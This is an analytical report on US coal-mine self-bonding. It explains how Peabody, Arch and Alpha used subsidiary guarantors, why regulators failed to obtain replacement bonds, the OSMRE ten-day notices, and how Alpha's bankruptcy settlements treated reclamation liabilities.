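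Both companies defended the arrangement. Peabody's spokesman told Reuters that the companies applying for self-bonds fully complied with state and federal requirements, and Arch's spokeswoman said that Arch Western met the state's requirements. OSMRE had already called the practice legal in a February 2015 fact sheet, which is quoted in *Reclamation Liability under the Surface Mining Control & Reclamation Act (SMCRA)*, a set of slides by Mark Squillace, a law professor at the University of Colorado. The agency accepted that Peabody and Arch might not meet the requirements, but wrote that "they are not the guarantors of their mines bonds." By June, an unnamed OSMRE official was asking Reuters how a subsidiary could qualify if its parent was unfit to self-bond.

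Squillace told Reuters that the arrangement was hard to reconcile with either the wording or the intent of the rules. Some lawyers thought the rules let a small company rely on a wealthy parent but did not let a parent rely on its subsidiary. The argument from wording seems weak, because the 1988 rule accepts any corporate guarantor that passes the test. The argument from intent is stronger, because OSMRE had justified the change with the example of a utility that had its own business and its own reasons to want the mine to succeed. A subsidiary of the same coal group adds no outside money.

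State regulators mostly considered only the subsidiary. *With bankruptcy looming, Illinois mine exemplifies self-bonding fears* (Lydersen, 2016) reports how Indiana and Illinois answered ELPC's complaints in March 2016, a month before Peabody went bankrupt. Indiana wrote that Peabody Investments had more than $10 million in tangible net worth and met the limit on liabilities. It said that whether Peabody had put its assets in one company and its debts in another was "not a matter for Indiana to decide". Illinois replied that the company was responsible for notifying regulators if it no longer qualified.

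But $10 million was far too little to support the self-bonds. Peabody's six Indiana mines would cost an estimated $163 million to clean up, and under the cap, self-bonding them alone required a tangible net worth of about $650 million.

Outsiders could not check whether the subsidiary had that much, because Peabody Investments did not publish accounts and Peabody asked the states to keep them confidential. Officials in five states either refused to release the figures or told Reuters that the company opposed their release. In July 2015 Wyoming confirmed that Peabody still qualified for self-bonding but revealed little about how it had reached that decision, according to *Wyoming regulators say Peabody complies self bonding requirements*, a commentary from the energy finance research group IEEFA.

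### Why a subsidiary's accounts can mislead

A subsidiary's guarantee can sometimes be better for the regulator than the parent's. A parent's main assets may be its shares in its subsidiaries, and when a company fails, its creditors are paid before its shareholders. If Peabody Investments had owned valuable mines and owed little, a claim against it could have been worth more than a claim against Peabody itself. This depended on what the subsidiary had promised the parent's lenders.

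Lenders to a parent company often ask its subsidiaries to guarantee the loan or pledge assets for it, because the lenders would otherwise rank behind the subsidiaries' creditors. A pledge does not change a subsidiary's net worth, because the subsidiary still owns the assets. A guarantee may not change it either. US accounting standards require a company to record a liability once it will probably have to pay and can estimate the amount. Since 2003 they have also required most guarantors to record a liability as soon as they give a guarantee, but they exempt a subsidiary that guarantees its parent's debt. The subsidiary must disclose the guarantee in the notes to its accounts, but it can leave the debt out of its liabilities until payment becomes probable.

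OSMRE's self-bonding rule defines liabilities as standard accounting does, so a subsidiary's guarantee of its parent's debt does not necessarily reduce the subsidiary's net worth. The subsidiary can look strong in its accounts until its parent is close to default, and then owe billions. OSMRE had assumed in 1983 that a company's other obligations would reduce its net worth.

ELPC claimed that Peabody Investments was in this position, with its assets pledged to the parent and its mines serving as collateral. In July 2016, a coalition of environmental groups wrote in Western Organization of Resource Councils' *Comments on Proposed Self-Bonding Rule Changes* (2016) that indebted coal companies had in many cases pledged the assets of virtually all their subsidiaries, including the guarantors of self-bonds. The groups said these subsidiaries were almost certain to go bankrupt with their parents,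 and they wanted regulators to count only assets free of the parent's debts.

The groups cite no loan agreements in their letter, so it doesn't prove that any particular guarantor had pledged its assets. Arch's case fits their account, however. Squillace notes that Arch and its subsidiary filed for bankruptcy less than a year after OSMRE defended the practice in its fact sheet.

A subsidiary can also lend money to its parent. It records the loan as an asset, though repayment depends on the parent's solvency. Arch Coal (2004) announced that Arch Western would borrow $250 million by issuing notes, use part of the money to pay off a $100 million loan, and lend the rest to Arch, which would use it to repay its own debts. These transactions would not reduce Arch Western's net worth, because the amount Arch owed it would offset its additional debt. But if Arch failed to repay, Arch Western would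 still owe the investors who held the notes.

Arch Western's *Amendment No. 1 to Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2006) corrected the classification of changes in the amounts Arch owed Arch Western for each year from 2003 to 2005, so this kind of lending was not a single transaction. These documents are about ten years older than the bankruptcy, and the balance may have been very different by 2015.

GAO pointed out in 2018 that a group in financial difficulty may use a subsidiary's assets to meet the parent's obligations, even without a pledge or a loan. The rules did not require a subsidiary applying for a self-bond to submit its parent's accounts. OSMRE officials told GAO that it would be hard to refuse a subsidiary on the basis of its parent's problems, since eligibility depended on the applicant. But in 1983 OSMRE had insisted that regulators could refuse a company that passed the test. ELPC's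 lawyer, Margrethe Kearney, similarly argued to Lydersen that states could request any information they thought useful. So regulators could probably have examined the parent's finances, but the federal rule did not require them to.

### A worked example

Suppose a subsidiary has $4.8 billion of assets, none of them intangible, and $1.6 billion of liabilities. Its tangible net worth is $3.2 billion, so it can guarantee up to $800 million of self-bonds, and it guarantees the full amount. Its assets include a $1.0 billion loan to its parent. It has also guaranteed $2.5 billion of the parent's debt, which does not appear on its balance sheet.

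The parent then defaults, and its lenders call the guarantee. The subsidiary gains a right to recover the money from its parent, but the parent cannot pay.

| | Accounts submitted to the regulator | After lenders call the guarantee | If the loan to the parent is also worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $4.8 billion | $4.8 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Total liabilities | $1.6 billion | $4.1 billion | $4.1 billion |
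| Tangible net worth | $3.2 billion | $0.7 billion | −$0.3 billion |
| Liabilities divided by net worth (limit 2.5) | 0.5 | 5.9 | Insolvent |
| Cap on self-bonds (25 percent) | $800 million | $175 million | None |

The subsidiary starts well within the limit on liabilities. The guarantee alone takes it well past the limit and reduces its net worth to less than the $800 million it has promised for reclamation. Once the loan to the parent is also worthless, the subsidiary is insolvent, even though its mines and equipment have kept their value. In practice the mines would be worth less too, because a fall in the price of coal would probably have caused the parent's default.

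A regulator who saw only the subsidiary's balance sheet would have had no reason to worry. The regulator could have found the guarantee in the notes to the accounts, but would also have needed the parent's accounts to judge how likely lenders were to demand payment under it.

### Checking the cap across states

The cap is nationwide, but each state decides separately whether to accept a self-bond. GAO found that a state might not know what a company had self-bonded in other states. The Interstate Mining Compact Commission, which represents state mining regulators, told GAO that regulators generally looked at activity in their own state.

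The guarantor in the example could exceed its cap without any single state noticing. If five states each accepted $300 million of its self-bonds, each state's amount would be well below the $800 million limit, but the total would be $1.5 billion, or 47 percent of the guarantor's tangible net worth. Peabody was self-bonded in five states. Outsiders could add up the group's self-bonds from its securities filings, but they could not compare the total with the guarantor's net worth because the subsidiary's accounts were confidential.

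Even perfect information would not have solved the problem, because the cap applies to each guarantor separately. Suppose a holding company has $3.2 billion of tangible net worth, including $2.0 billion in a subsidiary. The holding company could guarantee $800 million of self-bonds and the subsidiary another $500 million. Both would comply with the cap, even though the $1.3 billion total would exceed 40 percent of the holding company's tangible net worth.

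In March 2016, the environmental group WildEarth Guardians proposed a cap on self-bonding based on the ultimate parent company's net worth, which would prevent this double counting. At the end of 2014, such a cap would have limited Peabody to at most about $680 million in self-bonds, roughly half of what it had.

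## Why regulators did not obtain replacement bonds in time

A weak company's self-bond does no harm if the company replaces it before failing. In 1983, OSMRE expected states to watch companies' financial ratios and demand a replacement bond while a declining company could still buy one from a surety, according to the preamble in eCFR. Peabody replaced $27 million of self-bonds in Colorado just before it filed for bankruptcy, but the rest of its self-bonds were still in place when it filed. Alpha's and Arch's self-bonds in Wyoming were also still in place when those companies filed.

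### The 90-day duty

A company must tell the regulator immediately if it stops meeting the financial criteria or exceeds the 25 percent cap. It then has 90 days to post another kind of bond for the same amount. If it doesn't, it must stop mining and reclaim the site.

OSMRE added the duty to report after a state regulator asked how it would find out that a company's finances had changed. But this leaves the company to judge whether it has failed the test. Alpha warned West Virginia of a possible shortfall in February 2015 (Insurance Journal, *Alpha Natural Facing Big Insurance Buy for Abandoned Mines Shortfall*, 2015), yet three months later it insisted that it still qualified for self-bonding in Wyoming. Peabody maintained that its guarantor, Peabody Investments, remained eligible even during the bankruptcy. On that view Peabody had nothing to report, although Illinois was relying on it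 to notify the state if that changed.

Regulators can also check a company's finances themselves, but Wyoming looked only at audited year-end accounts. In the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Report of Coal Self-Bonding in Wyoming* (2018), an employee of the state regulator said that Wyoming law ruled out interim accounts and third-party reports. The federal rule, however, requires quarterly accounts with an application and lets regulators ask for other unaudited information. The employee warned that unaudited accounts could make a company look healthier than it was. That is a good reason to distrust favourable quarterly figures, but unfavourable ones would still have been useful.

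Wyoming approved about $700 million of Peabody's self-bonds in March 2015. Peabody lost $2 billion that year, and the group ended it with a net worth of $870 million against more than $1.4 billion of self-bonds nationwide, according to WildEarth Guardians. On 31 March 2016, Peabody began applying to renew its Wyoming self-bonds and disclosed a going-concern notice, a warning that it might not be able to stay in business. It filed for bankruptcy 13 days later. Wyoming and other states told the investigators that Peabody had been eligible when it applied. The investigators agreed, and found no false statements in its accounts.

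Wyoming had taken one precaution in 2015, requiring Peabody to notify it before using a credit line secured on the guarantor's assets. Using that credit line would have made it unsafe to rely on the guarantor's accounts, because lenders would have had a prior claim on its assets. The requirement could have alerted the state to that claim, but it gave the state no claim of its own.

OSMRE had also expected inspectors to notice financial trouble when a company fell behind on reclamation. But Arch's reclamation was on schedule at all seven of its Wyoming sites a month after it filed for bankruptcy, according to the Wyoming Department of Environmental Quality's *DEQ responds to OSM ten-day notice* (2016). Routine reclamation costs far less than closing a mine, so a company can keep up with it while running out of money to pay its lenders.

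### Alpha in Wyoming

Wyoming formally warned Alpha in April 2015 that the company did not meet the requirements for self-bonding (Carrier Management, 2015). On 29 May, after reviewing Alpha's 2014 accounts, the state found the company ineligible and gave it 90 days to replace $411 million of self-bonds.

Alpha disputed the calculation in a statement that day, calling the notice flawed and saying that it had used the same method, prescribed by the state, at every annual renewal (Alpha Natural Resources, 2015). According to *Alpha Natural Resources Asked To Post $411M In Bonding* (Joyce, 2015), the company also complained that the process was opaque and that it had too little opportunity to respond. The state replied that its process had not changed.

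Alpha then sued. WyoFile reported that a state judge postponed the case for settlement talks and that Alpha filed for Chapter 11 four days later. Alpha filed on 3 August, with 24 of the 90 days left, and had not replaced the self-bonds.

In September Governor Matt Mead announced an agreement that let Alpha keep mining during the bankruptcy. Wyoming promised not to enforce the bonding rules until Alpha had reorganised, in return for a $61 million superpriority claim if the company liquidated. Mead said this gave Alpha "an opportunity to stay in business", according to Vote Smart's *Governor Mead Announces Agreement Protecting Wyoming in Alpha Bankruptcy*. Alpha continued to mine at Belle Ayr and Eagle Butte without a valid bond.

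A related agreement allowed Alpha to renew its permit for the Eagle Butte mine. Shannon Anderson of the Powder River Basin Resource Council, a landowner group, objected that this ignored the law. Reclaiming Eagle Butte alone would cost almost $200 million, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Group Objects to Deal Allowing Wyoming Coal Permit Renewal*.

The bankruptcy court confirmed Alpha's reorganisation plan on 7 July 2016. A week later, environmental groups told OSMRE in comments that nobody had yet posted replacement bonds. GAO reports that the self-bonds were replaced about 17 months after Wyoming's order. That puts the replacement around October 2016, some 14 months after the original deadline.

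If Alpha had posted the new bond on the last permitted day, it would have done so 239 days after the date of the accounts that showed the problem. The state took 149 days to reach its finding, and the rule then gave Alpha 90 days to comply. The environmental groups, in a letter published by the Western Organization of Resource Councils, wanted to cut the 90 days to 30. That would have moved Alpha's deadline to 28 June, five weeks before it filed for bankruptcy. But a shorter deadline helps only if a surety or bank will still cover the company, and Alpha may have been too weak by then.

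### Why regulators hesitated

A company that no longer qualifies for self-bonding must either pay for another bond or stop mining, and both options make its finances worse. At least three of the 13 agencies and organisations that GAO interviewed said that regulators might therefore let it keep mining without another bond, hoping the revenue would help pay for reclamation. Wyoming reasoned this way about Alpha. GAO did not test whether waiting led to more reclamation.

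Environmental groups also recognised the dilemma. *Another Challenge Facing Coal* (2015), which Appalachian Voices published two weeks after Wyoming's order to Alpha, warned that strict enforcement would push companies closer to bankruptcy but that inaction could leave taxpayers with the bill.

Suppose a company has self-bonded $400 million and no longer qualifies. If the regulator enforces the rule, the company liquidates and the regulator collects $40 million, leaving $360 million unpaid. If the regulator waits, the company may recover and meet its obligations in full, or it may fail later and leave all $400 million unpaid.

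If the probability of recovery is *p*, the expected loss from waiting is (1 − *p*) × $400 million. This is less than $360 million whenever *p* is more than 10 percent. A regulator who wants to minimise the unpaid cost should therefore wait even if the company will probably fail.

The company's managers also know that enforcement would leave the state worse off, so they have little reason to spend scarce cash on a surety bond to prevent enforcement. The threat to stop the mine is weakest when the company is in the most trouble, because enforcement is then most likely to destroy the company.

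A settlement can make waiting even more attractive. Suppose the company gives the regulator a priority claim that would pay $60 million if the company later liquidated. The loss if waiting fails is then $340 million, less than the loss from enforcing, so the regulator should wait no matter how small the chance of recovery. This may help explain why Wyoming accepted a claim that covered only a fraction of Alpha's self-bonds.

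The example leaves out other reasons regulators had to wait. When a mine closes, the state loses jobs and tax revenue immediately, while it may not have to pay for an unfunded cleanup for years. But reclamation can become more expensive if mining continues. If waiting raised the possible loss to $450 million, the company would need a better than 20 percent chance of recovery to justify waiting.

### Does enforcement cause liquidation?

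The 10 percent figure holds only if enforcement always causes liquidation. If the company might instead find another bond, the expected loss from enforcing is smaller and the case for waiting is much weaker.

| Chance that enforcement causes liquidation | Expected loss from enforcing | Chance of recovery needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $360 million | More than 10% |
| 75% | $270 million | More than 32.5% |
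| 50% | $180 million | More than 55% |
| 25% | $90 million | More than 77.5% |

Barba (2016) reported that Peabody told the bankruptcy court it could not keep operating its mines if it had to secure the full amount of its self-bonds. Wyoming's regulators feared that litigation would make Alpha more likely to liquidate. Both had an interest in making these arguments, since Peabody was trying to avoid posting replacement bonds and the state was defending its decision not to demand them. But Peabody's claim is plausible, because it would have had to find more than $1 billion of cover while bankrupt.

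Colorado provides the best evidence that a company close to bankruptcy could still obtain some surety cover. On 16 February 2016 the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE) asked the state to investigate Peabody's self-bonds at five sites. By 11 April Colorado had received surety bonds for the full amount at all five, according to the agency's *OSMRE Determination of DRMS Response to TDNS* (2016). Peabody filed for Chapter 11 two days later and kept operating.

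However, Colorado needed only $27 million, less than 3 percent of Peabody's total. Peabody was also trying to sell its main mine there, and Colorado had already told the prospective buyer that it would refuse a self-bond, so the sale may have given Peabody a reason to obtain the bonds. Colorado may also have succeeded partly because other states did not make the same demand, since a company may be able to satisfy the first state that insists but not all of them at once.

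Alpha's case is harder to interpret. The company went bankrupt 66 days after Wyoming's order, which fits the view that enforcement is dangerous, but it was already deep in debt and might have filed anyway. It kept its mines open under Chapter 11 and eventually replaced its self-bonds, so an order to post a bond can push a company into restructuring without making it liquidate. An order to stop mining is more dangerous because it cuts off revenue, but Wyoming never issued one, so the case doesn't directly show what effect it would have had.

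The danger also depends on when the regulator acts. Suppose a healthy company has a 95 percent chance of meeting its obligations without intervention, and a demand for a new bond has a 2 percent chance of causing liquidation. Using the same losses as before, the expected loss is $20 million from waiting and about $7 million from demanding the bond. Once the company is in trouble, its chance of meeting its obligations might fall to 60 percent, and the chance that a demand causes liquidation might rise to 50 percent. The expected loss is then $160 million from waiting and $180 million from demanding the bond. The regulator would do better to act early, but the 90-day duty does not apply while the company still passes the test.

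A regulator's leniency towards one company also affects what the next expects, which the example leaves out by treating each company separately. Wyoming's agreement with Alpha mirrored one that West Virginia had already made. When Wyoming later defended its settlement with Arch, it pointed out that the court in Alpha's bankruptcy had found West Virginia's agreement lawful. A state that refused to settle with the first company might have lost more in that case, but it would have given the others a stronger reason to replace their self-bonds early.

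### The ten-day notices of 2016

OSMRE can challenge a state's inaction by sending it a ten-day notice. It must send one when it has reason to believe that a mine is violating the law, unless the danger is so urgent that the agency has to act immediately. The state then has ten days to correct the violation or show good cause for not doing so. Good cause can include evidence that there is no violation, or a need for more time to determine whether there is one.

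On 21 January 2016 OSMRE sent Wyoming two notices. One was about Alpha, which was mining without having replaced its self-bonds, according to Inside Energy's *Feds Alert DEQ To Potential Reclamation Bonding Violations* (2016). The other followed a complaint citizens' groups had made about Arch five weeks earlier. In the Western Organization of Resource Councils' *Citizen Complaint Re Arch Coal* (2015), the groups argued that neither Arch nor its subsidiaries still qualified for self-bonding. OSMRE asked Wyoming to consider more recent financial information and respond to the allegation that the guarantor's assets were collateral for the parent's debt.

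OSMRE extended the deadlines to 12 February for Alpha and 22 February for Arch (Barba 2016), giving the state 22 and 32 days instead of ten.

Wyoming replied that it had corrected any violation by Alpha, partly by securing the $61 million claim. Inside Energy's *DEQ To Feds Alleged Coal Cleanup Violation Has Been Corrected* (2016) reported that Alpha would have to provide assurance for the full amount only if it emerged from bankruptcy. Wyoming would have needed the full bond most if Alpha had failed to emerge.

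Wyoming said that it had followed its rules in dealing with Arch and that its settlement set a firm timetable for ending the company's self-bonds. It also said that the public had not incurred "one dollar in reclamation liability" and that no miner had lost a job because of its actions. The claim about liability was true in that taxpayers had not yet paid anything, but the mines were still open and the risk remained. Wyoming also quoted an OSMRE evaluation from August 2015, the month Alpha filed for bankruptcy, which found that the state ran its self-bonding programme "in full compliance" with its rules.

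WildEarth Guardians complained about Peabody on 8 February, while the company was still solvent, and the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE) sent notices to Wyoming, Colorado and New Mexico. The complaint alleged that Peabody had failed the financial test, exceeded the cap, and failed to report this or replace its bonds within 90 days. OSMRE told Colorado in its *Ten-Day Notice Narrative* (2016) that it had not yet determined whether there were any violations. It sent no notice for a sixth Colorado site named in the complaint because a surety bond already covered it. By July, OSMRE had also sent notices to Illinois and Indiana.

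OSMRE had to accept a state's response unless that response was "arbitrary, capricious, or an abuse of discretion", so it could not reject a decision just because it would have made a different one. Colorado's response was easy to accept because the state had obtained the bonds.

OSMRE did not reject Wyoming's reply on Alpha until 11 July, 172 days after sending the notice. It wrote that the state had given Alpha a "free pass" and called the state's interpretation of the rules "irrational", according to *Feds Say Wyoming Was Wrong On Alpha* (Paterson, 2016). The finding came too late to protect Wyoming during the bankruptcy, because the court had already confirmed Alpha's reorganisation plan and a settlement between the company and federal agencies had dealt with the missing bonds.

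Mead responded that OSMRE's approach would close mines, put miners out of work and so shift the cost of reclamation to taxpayers. In the Wyoming Department of Environmental Quality's *DEQ responds to OSMREs recent Determination regarding Alphas Ten-Day Notice* (2016), the state asked OSMRE to review its decision and argued that the timing showed the decision was political. The timing made the finding less useful, but it does not show that OSMRE was wrong about the missing bond.

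### Later changes to the notices

OSMRE has since rewritten the notice procedure three times. *OSM Finalizes Oversight Rules to Closely Resemble 2020 Version* (National Law Review, 2026), by a law firm that favours the latest change, compares the versions.

The 2020 rule limited the scope of the notices and was meant to resolve weaknesses in a state's programme by changing the programme itself. In April 2024 OSMRE made it easier to challenge a state. Citizens could report a possible violation to OSMRE without first consulting the state, and OSMRE could send notices about how a state ran its programme as well as about violations at particular sites.

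In February 2026 OSMRE largely returned to the 2020 version, effective 23 March. The state must again have notice of an alleged violation and an opportunity to correct it. Citizens who request a federal inspection must allege a violation at a specific mine. OSMRE can use information from any source when deciding whether it has reason to believe a violation exists. It kept the 2024 provision that lets it combine similar possible violations in one notice.

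The requirement to name a mine would probably not have blocked the 2016 complaint about Peabody's Colorado operations, which listed individual permits. A complaint that Wyoming ignored quarterly accounts would be more likely to fail that requirement, because it concerns how the state judges every self-bonded company. The 2024 rule suited that kind of complaint better.

The law firm argues that the 2024 rule led to many more complaints and notices without clear evidence of better enforcement. But Citizens Coal Council and other groups, commenting on a draft of the notice rules, objected that correcting a state's whole programme was too slow to replace prompt action at individual mines. For self-bonds, the speed of that action matters more than the number of notices, because Alpha filed for bankruptcy just over two months after Wyoming's order.

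## How the three bankruptcies treated the self-bonds

When Alpha, Arch and Peabody filed for Chapter 11, each had a duty to restore its self-bonded mines and had promised to pay the state if it did not. Bankruptcy often cuts a promise to pay money to a fraction of its face value, but a company that survives usually still has to restore the land. The states therefore depended on the companies surviving and on the bonds the companies would have to post before leaving bankruptcy.

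### The order in which creditors get paid

If a company liquidates, usually under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy law, a trustee sells its assets and pays its creditors in a fixed order. Secured creditors, who have a claim on particular assets, take the proceeds of those assets up to what they are owed. The trustee distributes the rest in this order:

- administrative expenses, which are the costs of running the company and the case since it filed;
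- priority debts, such as some unpaid wages and taxes;
- ordinary unsecured debts, such as most suppliers' bills and any part of a loan that its collateral did not cover;
- shareholders.

A group of creditors gets nothing until the trustee has paid the groups above it in full. If the money runs out partway through a group, its members generally share the remainder in proportion to their claims. As OSMRE had expected in 1983, a self-bond normally counts as an ordinary unsecured debt, because the company made the promise before it filed for bankruptcy and pledged nothing to back it.

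In Chapter 11 the company instead proposes a plan to divide its value among its creditors, in broadly the same order. The court can generally confirm the plan only if liquidation or another reorganisation is unlikely to follow. A regulator who doubts the company's forecasts can oppose the plan on this ground.

### Why the duty to reclaim can survive

A bankruptcy filing triggers the automatic stay, which bars creditors from suing the company or collecting debts from it. A police-power exception lets governments keep enforcing health, safety and environmental laws. They can order the company to obey these laws but cannot collect a money judgment from it.

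Obeying an environmental order costs money, so the difference between enforcing one and collecting a debt is not obvious. A federal appeals court distinguished them in *Penn Terra v. Department of Environmental Resources* (1984), a case about unreclaimed coal mines in Pennsylvania. The state wanted a bankrupt operator to do reclamation work it had agreed to before filing for bankruptcy. The court allowed this because the state was trying to prevent future harm, not to collect compensation for past harm.

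Another provision, 28 U.S.C. 959(b), requires a company in Chapter 11 to manage its property according to state law. A bankrupt coal company that keeps mining must therefore keep reclaiming, and it still needs a valid bond. In *Safety-Kleen v. Wyche* (2001), the Fourth Circuit appeals court applied the police-power exception to South Carolina's financial assurance rules. It held that the automatic stay did not prevent the state from enforcing them against a bankrupt landfill operator, because their main purpose was to deter environmental harm.

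The Fourth Circuit's decision was binding in Virginia, where Alpha filed, so Wyoming and West Virginia had a good argument that they could still demand new bonds from the company. Arch and Peabody filed in Missouri, where the decision was persuasive but not binding. The law therefore probably left the states free to insist on full bonds.

A cleanup duty can also become a debt. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the state had obtained an order requiring William Kovacs to clean up a hazardous waste site. When he did not, a receiver took over the site, and Kovacs later filed for personal bankruptcy. The Supreme Court held that bankruptcy could wipe out the obligation because the state now wanted only money from him. It added that anyone in possession of the site still had to comply with Ohio's environmental laws.

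*Kovacs* points to a weakness of self-bonds. While a company runs its mine, the state can require it to reclaim the land. But to use the self-bond, the state must declare the company in default and demand payment, and that claim ranks with the company's other unsecured debts.

*Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986) gives states some protection in a liquidation. A trustee can normally abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth, and the trustee in *Midlantic* wanted to abandon sites contaminated with waste oil. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect the public from identified hazards. But the Court described this as a narrow exception, and many lower courts have applied it only to imminent dangers, which might include a leaking waste pond but not an unfilled pit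 on remote grassland. Even if the trustee has to keep the site, the company may have no money left to restore it.

A company that reorganises, by contrast, still exists and still needs mining permits. In *United States v. Apex Oil* (2009), another appeals court held that a Chapter 11 reorganisation had not freed a company from a later cleanup order, because the law behind the order did not entitle the government to money instead. On that reasoning, a coal company's duty to reclaim should survive its reorganisation, but its self-bond is more vulnerable to discharge because it is a promise to pay money.

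### What a superpriority claim gives a state

Superpriority claims were a compromise between the companies, which needed permission to keep mining without full bonds, and Wyoming, which wanted a stronger claim than an ordinary unsecured one. The company and the state agree on a sum, with the court's approval, but the company pays nothing on the claim while it keeps operating. If it liquidates and leaves its mines unreclaimed, the state can claim its reclamation costs up to that sum, ahead of ordinary administrative expenses and unsecured debts. The rest of the self-bond remains an ordinary unsecured claim.

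A superpriority claim gives the state higher priority for whatever is left after secured lenders are paid from their collateral, but there may be very little left. It does not automatically rank ahead of those lenders. To be paid before them, the state needs a carve-out, an agreement by the lenders that it can take a fixed sum from their collateral first.

Suppose a company with $400 million of self-bonds liquidates. It owes secured lenders $2 billion, but their collateral sells for only $1.5 billion. Its other assets sell for $30 million, less than its unpaid administrative expenses. No other creditor has a claim of the same rank as the state's.

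| State's position | State receives | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unsecured claim | Nothing | $400 million |
| $60 million superpriority claim, behind the lenders' collateral | $30 million | $370 million |
| $60 million carve-out from the lenders' collateral | $60 million | $340 million |

Even with the carve-out, the state recovers only 15 percent of what it needs. A full surety bond would have paid up to $400 million, regardless of how much the company owed its lenders.

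If the company reorganises, the superpriority claim matters mostly as a bargaining tool. A Chapter 11 plan must generally pay such claims in full unless the holder accepts other terms, so a state can ask for replacement bonds in exchange for giving up its claim. It can demand full replacement only if it has not already agreed to accept less.

### Alpha: interim agreements with two states

Alpha filed for bankruptcy on 3 August 2015 with about $676 million of self-bonds, according to securities filings cited in Hals's *Alpha Natural Resources Reaches Deal with U.S. to Exit Bankruptcy, Clean-Up Mines*. Of this, $411 million was in Wyoming and more than $244 million was in West Virginia.

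Coal Age's *Alpha Works With Wyoming Regulators on Self-Bonding Deal* reports that Wyoming, in return for its $61 million superpriority claim, agreed to wait for replacement bonds and not to revoke Alpha's permits. The missing bonds also would not stop Alpha from getting a new mine permit, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Wyoming was therefore prepared to let the company take on more reclamation while the existing work remained almost entirely unsecured.

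In West Virginia, Alpha told the state after filing for bankruptcy that it might no longer qualify for self-bonding. WQBE's *Alpha and Regulators Reach Agreement* reports that the state ordered Alpha to replace the self-bonds, then settled. Under a consent order of 7 December 2015, Alpha agreed to reduce its self-bonded obligations, continue reclamation and provide $39 million in financial commitments. The Sierra Club and two West Virginia environmental groups objected. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that Judge Kevin Huennekens overruled them and called the agreement fair and equitable.

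The two states' sums, $61 million and $39 million, total exactly $100 million. The states may have been dividing a fixed amount that Alpha's lenders were willing to let regulators have, in which case neither sum reflected what reclamation would cost if Alpha failed.

### The division of Alpha

In February 2016 Alpha announced that it would sell its most profitable operations to its secured lenders, a group of hedge funds led by Citicorp North America. The lenders created Contura Energy to own these operations and forgave debt in return. Jones Day's *Alpha Natural Resources plan goes effective* (2016) lists what Contura would get: the two Powder River Basin mines, all of Alpha's Pennsylvania coal operations, and some mines and reserves in West Virginia and Virginia. The reorganised Alpha would keep more than 20 mining complexes in West Virginia, including many sites where only reclamation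 remained.

This division followed the order in which creditors were paid, since the lenders' collateral included the best mines. But it also separated the mines whose income could pay for reclamation from many of the mines that needed it. West Virginia's regulator feared that all but one of Alpha's sites in the state would lack money for bonds, reclamation and water treatment. The state objected to the sale and began demanding evidence from Alpha and the hedge funds, according to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *DEP Reaches Agreement in Principle with Alpha Natural Resources*.

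The federal government also objected. Contura could not mine in the Powder River Basin without Alpha's federal coal leases, and the Interior Department threatened to block their transfer unless somebody replaced the self-bonds, as the Casper Star-Tribune's *Contura Acquires Wyoming Assets After Alpha's Bankruptcy Emergence* reports. Government lawyers also demanded to question Alpha's financial experts under oath. The Sierra Club thought their testimony could have shown that the plan's forecasts were flimsy, which might have led the court to reject the plan as unfeasible.

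The parties settled in time for a hearing on 7 July 2016, where Huennekens said he would approve the plan. He entered the order on 12 July. Under the settlement, Contura had to provide surety or collateral bonds for the full $411 million in Wyoming to take over the mine permits there, and could not self-bond, according to *Self-bonds booted in Alpha bankruptcy agreement*, a statement by the Western Organization of Resource Councils. Wyoming was not a party to the federal settlement.

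According to the Wyoming Mining Association's *Bankruptcy Court Approves Alpha Natural Resources Bankruptcy Plan, Ends Self-Bonding*, Wyoming regulators would still set the reclamation obligations and had recently introduced policies to reduce estimated bonding costs. A lower estimate would let a company replace a self-bond in full with a smaller surety bond. That is harmless if the old estimate was too high, but it makes "full replacement" a less exact standard.

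### What West Virginia got

The Interior Department said that the deal would eliminate Alpha's self-bonds. That was not true in West Virginia, where Alpha Natural Resources' *Permitting and Reclamation Plan Settlement Agreement for the State of West Virginia* (2016) set different deadlines for different kinds of site:

- Where Alpha was still mining, it had to post surety bonds, cash or letters of credit within 30 days of the plan taking effect.
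- Where it had paused mining because of the market, it had 180 days.
- Where only reclamation remained, it could keep self-bonding for up to ten years. It had to cut these self-bonds by 25 percent by the end of 2020, by half by the end of 2023, and to nothing by July 2026.

Active and paused mines accounted for about $100 million of bonds. The Sierra Club estimated that up to $150 million would remain self-bonded at the other sites, which is consistent with the original total of about $244 million.

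The remaining self-bonds were now partly secured. Alpha had already posted a $15 million letter of credit and had to add $24 million in cash or another letter of credit. West Virginia could draw on this $39 million, which covered only about a quarter of the amount still self-bonded, if Alpha forfeited a self-bond. The state also obtained a claim on restricted cash accounts and other collateral.

The agreement kept the weakest bonds at the sites with the least income. Alpha had a reason to find bonds for its working mines because it needed to keep their permits. An owner has no such reason to bond a site with no coal left to sell, and a surety has little to gain from covering one for a struggling company.

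A separate contract, Alpha Natural Resources' *Reclamation Funding Agreement* (2016), provided money for this work in West Virginia, Kentucky, Virginia, Illinois and Tennessee. Alpha would pay $109 million by the end of 2025, plus half of its free cash flow, the cash left after running and investing in the business. Contura would pay $50 million by 2020. It would pay up to another $50 million between 2021 and 2025 if Alpha's cash-flow contributions by the end of 2020 totaled less than $50 million. The lenders would provide $5 million for water treatment, and Alpha would provide another $15 million.

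These payments come to $229 million. The Sierra Club called that the maximum available for reclamation in Appalachia, although Alpha would owe more if its cash flow was good. Only the $229 million had a fixed schedule or Contura's backing. The Sierra Club put West Virginia's share at about $183 million, while Alpha estimated its obligations there at $317 million. The state had estimated reclamation and water treatment costs at roughly $1 billion, without discounting future costs to their present value.

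The payment schedule widened the gap, because most of the promised money would not yet have arrived if Alpha failed early. By the end of 2018, the fixed payments from Alpha and Contura, excluding water treatment, would total only $53 million. West Virginia's initial 83 percent share of that would be about $44 million.

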